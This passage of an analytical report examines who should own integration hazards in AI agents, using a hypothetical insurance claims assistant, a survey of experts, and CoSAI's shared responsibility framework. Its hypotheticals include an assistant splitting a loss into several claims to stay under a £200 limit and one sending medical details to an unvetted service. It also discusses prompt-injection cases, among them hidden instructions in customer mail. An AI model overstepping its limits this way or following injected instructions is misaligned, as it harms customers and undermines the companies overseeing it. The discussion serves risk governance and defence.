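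The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts. Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and on most of those, at least 90% of the experts were within a point of the median. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 on most risks. People affected by AI decisions received 2 or 3 on most, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

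These ratings are weaker evidence about integration hazards than they appear. The 24 risks are broad and include weapons, unemployment and environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues argue that for some of the most severe risks, action by a deployer would come too late or be too small. That is plausible for a weapon designed with a model's help, but an insurer can stop a wrong payment before the money is sent. The survey also defines a "deployer" as any company that puts AI into its products or services, so it groups integrators with deployers, and none of its categories fits a payment company.

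The rating also combines judgments about who ought to lead, who has the skills, and who contributes to the harm. A model provider could score 5 for its skills even if an expert thought somebody else ought to lead. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these judgments, and say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

Few of the experts worked for the companies they rated most responsible. Among those who gave an employer, 45% were at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis. The bank is likely to be a deployer, so it would benefit from a finding that developers are responsible.

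### The integrator or deployer as owner

The case for making the integrator or deployer own an integration hazard has three premises. These companies create the combination by choosing the model's tools, data and permissions. They know what the system is for, so they can foresee what might go wrong. They also gain from using it, so it is fair that they do the work.

A minority of the surveyed experts took this view. One, who had worked for a deployer, argued that deployers should be primarily responsible for privacy because they choose the vendors, decide how long to keep data, and are the only companies with a continuing relationship with the users. Another argued that security vulnerabilities lie in the AI system, not the model, since nobody expects a system to secure itself.

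An insurer can own a hazard even when it has little control over the products it connects, because it decides what to use the assistant for. The payment company may offer only a key with full access, and a small insurer may be unable to get a finished assistant changed. Owning a hazard sometimes means giving up a useful feature. If the insurer can't limit the key, it can leave payments to staff.

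Ownership is harder to assign when the integrator and the deployer are different companies. Suppose a software company sells an assistant that can open new claims, and the insurer sets a limit of £200 per claim. The seller doesn't know the limit, and the insurer doesn't realise that the assistant can open claims. The assistant can then split a large loss into several claims, each within the limit. Both companies chose the permissions, so assigning the hazard to "whoever chose the permissions" doesn't settle which of them should own it.

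The premise about foresight holds less well for tools that the agent connects to while it is running. Suppose a customer sends a receipt in Polish. The assistant finds a translation service in an online directory and sends it the customer's whole letter, including medical details. Nobody at the insurer or the integrator chose that service or had heard of it.

However, somebody chose to let the assistant use the directory. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, draw a comparison with American law on people who act through others. A company must take reasonable care when it selects an AI agent. If that agent then selects other agents for parts of the task, the company is more likely to have a duty to supervise. The same reasoning applies to tools. The integrator cannot review a service it has never heard of, but it can restrict the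 assistant to an approved list, or block it from sending personal data to services not on the list.

Model updates are a more serious problem. Suppose the old version sent every blurred receipt to staff, while the new one estimates the amount. The system now has a new hazard, though the integrator and the insurer have changed nothing. They can keep the old version only until the provider withdraws it. If a full test takes three weeks and the provider gives one week's notice, the insurer must either run an untested system or switch it off.

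It is fair to make the integrator or deployer responsible for the effects of an update only if the provider gives enough notice and explains what has changed. Similarly, one expert in the survey held the deployer primarily responsible for matching a system to its use, but raised the developer's rating because the expert thought developers should tell deployers clearly what their models can do, but don't.

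The premise about benefit is the least decisive, because the model provider also earns a fee on every claim. Teichmann answers that if only providers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly and rely on the provider's certification. A bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should therefore spend some of the savings on compliance. This is a good reason to give the deployer some of the duties, but not all of them.

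### The model provider as owner

The opposing view is that the provider should own the hazard, because only the provider can retrain the model. One weakness can appear in every product built on the same model, and addressing it once at its source takes less work than addressing it separately in each product.

Gabison and Xian describe the economic theory behind this argument, in which liability belongs with whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. A user may be unable to tell whether an AI agent is defective, or to change it if it is. Suppose 1,000 companies build on one model, and each would have to spend £20,000 to reduce attacks by hidden instructions, for a total of £20 million. If the provider could achieve the same result with £5 million of training, making the provider responsible would save £15 million.

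Some integration hazards are not shared weaknesses of the model. A better model would not remove H-014, for example. A supporter of provider ownership can reply that the argument applies only to weaknesses that come with the model, such as following hidden instructions. This narrower position is easier to defend, but it does not cover integration hazards in general.

The cost argument also depends on the provider's fix being complete. A complete fix for prompt injection may be impossible, and one expert in the survey added that the safeguards outside the model are also prone to errors. If the 1,000 companies still have to spend £20,000 each on limiting permissions, the total cost rises to £25 million.

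The extra £5 million may still be worth spending, because the two measures reinforce each other. Suppose 4% of attacks get past the model, and limits on permissions prevent harm in nine out of ten of those cases. Then 0.4% of attacks cause harm. If better training reduces the 4% to 1%, only 0.1% of attacks cause harm. So the provider should reduce the weakness and report how much remains, and each integrator still has to decide whether that is acceptable in its own product.

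The premise about retraining is true, but being able to change the model is of limited use without knowing the product. Gabison and Xian note that providers may resist liability for risks they cannot quantify, because they cannot anticipate how customers will deploy their AI. They suggest that companies divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified the parties' rights. For example, a provider could charge more for assistants that can make payments than for those that can only read. The integrator would have to report each change in what the assistant can do, and the provider would need someone to assess it.

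Teichmann partly addresses the problem of missing context by proposing that each company assess the risks it can foresee at its own stage. A provider can foresee that some customers will let a model read mail from strangers and move money, even if it doesn't know which customers will. It could test that combination and publish the result, but it still couldn't tell whether a particular insurer's assistant can open every customer's file.

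Making the provider responsible for everything could also lead it to restrict the model too much. One expert, writing about discrimination, argued that knife makers would make blunt knives if the law held them more responsible than users for knife crime. A provider that had to answer for every misdirected payment might stop its model from making payments at all, even for insurers that check every payee. It could instead allow payments only for customers that prove they have such a check, but then it would be inspecting its customers' products.

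Even where the provider is the best owner, it may not act without outside pressure. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, points out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while everyone benefits. It therefore recommends rules and enforcement. The same reasoning applies to an integrator trying to sell its assistant before a competitor does.

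### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, tries to assign an owner to each component of an AI system instead of choosing one owner for the whole system. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which CoSAI's governing board approved on 26 May, divides a system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Each component within a layer should have "exactly one accountable party", which answers for the result, though other parties may do some of the work.

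In CoSAI's example, a prompt injection attack gets past a customer service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties are each accountable for something different.

| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | How susceptible the model is to prompt injection, and documenting its known weaknesses |
| Platform provider | Protections that contain the damage, such as keeping different customers' processes apart |
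| Application developer | Safeguards in the application, checks on input, and limits on the data the chatbot can reach |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and planning for incidents |

After an attack, the companies would ask "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each?" instead of arguing about who was to blame. This would be an improvement, because the search for the right teams helped delay the repair of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

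The approach assumes that dividing up the components also divides up the hazards. Suppose the deploying organisation gives the chatbot access to full customer records, believing that staff check every reply. The application developer sends replies automatically, believing that the chatbot can open only the sender's record. Each company's controls work as intended, but personal data still reaches a stranger. The cause is that each company was wrong about the other's controls, so asking which layer's controls failed would not find it.

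CoSAI has a reply to this objection. Its table for the application layer lists "integration security" and "data connections" as separate components and makes the application developer accountable for both. The application developer therefore owns the interaction and should have asked whether staff really check the replies. But the application developer is the integrator, so with this reply the component approach gives almost the same answer as integrator ownership and has the same difficulties with model updates.

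The reply also doesn't cover every interaction, because some of CoSAI's own tables depart from the rule of one accountable party. For retrieved context, the accountable party is the customer on rented infrastructure and the application developer in a finished product, but the entry for a managed platform is "Shared". The customer's entry for coordinating several agents is also "Shared". These exceptions matter because retrieved documents can carry hidden instructions and agents can pass on one another's errors. A separate table of the evidence each party should keep lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

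CoSAI elsewhere defines "Shared" to mean that each party has its own complementary obligations, which could justify these entries. For retrieved context, the platform could be responsible for fetching the right documents and the customer for their contents. That division would restore the rule, but the entry for retrieved context doesn't specify it. Even with that division, a hostile email that a customer has saved in a claims file could have no owner, because the platform fetched the right file and the customer didn't write the email.

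Accountability also changes with an agent's autonomy, which CoSAI grades from level 0 to level 5. If staff approve every payment, the claims assistant is at level 2 and the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. If staff handle only exceptions, it is at level 4 and the developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform. A claims manager who stops reviewing payments to save time would change who is accountable, perhaps without either company knowing. CoSAI asks organisations to document the level for more autonomous agents and review it quarterly, so the record could be wrong for up to three months.

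H-014 shows another gap, because none of CoSAI's eight roles describes a payment company that isn't in the AI business. The application developer is accountable for the connection to the payment service, but nobody is accountable for what the service checks.

Finally, the approach assumes that a company will act once it knows it is accountable. CoSAI sets no penalties and leaves enforcement to law, contracts and company policy. That is reasonable for a voluntary framework, and its tables could save a lot of time when drafting a contract. But until a contract includes the assignments of accountability, a supplier can ignore them.

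### Joint ownership with a named lead

When several companies each hold some of the information and controls for a hazard, they could own it jointly, with one of them in the lead. The UK Ministry of Defence uses an older version of this, in which each control has its own owner and one person has overall authority. Saeri and colleagues similarly propose that, for AI risks in general, model developers and governance bodies keep primary responsibility while other companies add further layers of defence.

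The argument's first premise, that no company can manage the hazard alone, is strictly speaking false for H-014, because the integrator could block every payment to an account that isn't on file. But this would also block payments to customers' new accounts, and the payment company may be the only one able to check the name on a new account. One company can often remove a hazard by removing a feature, but it takes several to keep the feature and make it safe.

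The next premise is that joint ownership makes companies share what they know. The obvious objection is the work of coordinating them. If a payment company, a model provider, an integrator and an insurer each made a separate arrangement with every other, they would need six arrangements. With one company as lead, they would need three, each between the lead and another company. For 11 companies, the numbers are 55 and 10. A lead therefore reduces the work considerably, although somebody at each company still has to answer the lead's questions.

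The most serious objection is that shared responsibility can become nobody's responsibility. Saeri and colleagues call this an accountability sink. Suppose a sole owner would investigate 80% of worrying reports. If four companies own the hazard equally, each may expect the others to act and investigate only 20%. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them investigates is

1 − 0.8⁴

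or about 59%, which is worse than having one owner. If one of the four is the named lead and still investigates 80% of reports, the chance rises to about 90%. But if the lead also relaxes, and investigates only 50%, it falls to 74%. Joint ownership with a lead is better than sole ownership only if the lead works nearly as hard as a sole owner would.

The companies can make that more likely by giving the lead a duty that doesn't depend on the others. For H-014, the lead would have to keep the entry open until each control had an owner and had passed a test. The payment company would have to state in writing whether it checks names, and the model provider would have to announce updates in advance. If an answer didn't arrive by the agreed date, the lead would switch off payments to new accounts.

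The lead does not need to be able to give orders to other companies. An insurer, for example, can't make a large model provider change its model, but it can stop its own assistant from using that model to make payments. The lead should therefore be a company that can stop the dangerous action without anyone's permission. This is usually the integrator before release and the insurer once the system is running. The two should record the handover in the hazard log, because otherwise each may believe the other is in charge.

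A small insurer may have the power to stop the system but not the expertise to judge when to do so. Teichmann's principle of capability would give a small insurer simpler duties than a large one. The integrator could remain the lead owner of the hazard for all its small customers and charge for the service, provided its contract allows it to switch off payments.

### How the answers differ for the claims assistant

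The table applies each view to one example of each kind of hazard, with two rows for hazards of authority. It treats the model provider, integrator and insurer as separate companies.

| Hazard | Integrator or deployer | Model provider | One party per component | Joint, with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's mail contains hidden instructions | Integrator | Model provider | Four parties, each for its own controls | Integrator leads before release, insurer afterwards |
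| Small errors over many steps end in a wrong payment | Insurer | Model provider | Model provider for the model, integrator for the workflow | Insurer leads |
| The assistant splits one loss into several small claims | Integrator or insurer | Model provider | Integrator | Insurer leads |
| The assistant accepts another company's agent's word that a customer approved a repair | Each company for its own agent | Each provider for its own model | Shared | No obvious lead |
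| Ten insurers' assistants misread the same shop's receipts | Each insurer separately | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider leads |

For hidden instructions, the choice of owner affects what happens first. If the model provider owns the hazard, the insurer has a reason to wait for a better model while its assistant can still open every customer's file. If the integrator owns it, the integrator will probably limit access at once, but the provider will be under less pressure to improve the model. The component approach gives both of them work, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to combine the provider's attack rate with the insurer's permissions and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as a lead would.

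Provider ownership doesn't suit errors that accumulate, because each step can perform as the provider promised while a long workflow still fails on most claims. The component approach is better, but the failure depends on both the model's accuracy and the workflow's length, which different parties control. The insurer is best placed to lead because it can test complete claims.

When the assistant splits one loss into several claims, only the second view assigns the hazard to the model provider, which doesn't know the insurer's limits. The other three assign it to the integrator or the insurer. These two companies can agree on a limit on total payments to each customer before the wider debate ends.

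The misread receipts are the strongest case for ownership by the model provider, because no single insurer has much reason to investigate and ten separate repairs would cost more than one. However, the insurers have to pass on their complaints to the provider and review refused claims until the new version arrives. Other harms across many users need a different owner. For example, the insurer should take charge of letters from customers in crisis, because it can send them to staff without waiting for the provider.

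None of the four views works well when the agents belong to different companies. The insurer is well placed to own its side of the exchange because it can ask the customer about the repair. But the repair firm's agent may send the same false report to 50 other insurers, and no insurer can switch that agent off.

An outside body could take the lead on such exchanges. The survey's high ratings for governments, regulators and standards bodies give this some support, though they cover much broader risks. An insurance trade association might be quicker, since it could collect reports from its members and require any agent that submits a repair bill to attach proof of the customer's approval. One expert in the survey suggested pressing the companies that carry messages between agents and tools to require authentication for sensitive requests. Authentication would show which agent sent the message,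 but the insurer would still have to find out whether the customer agreed.
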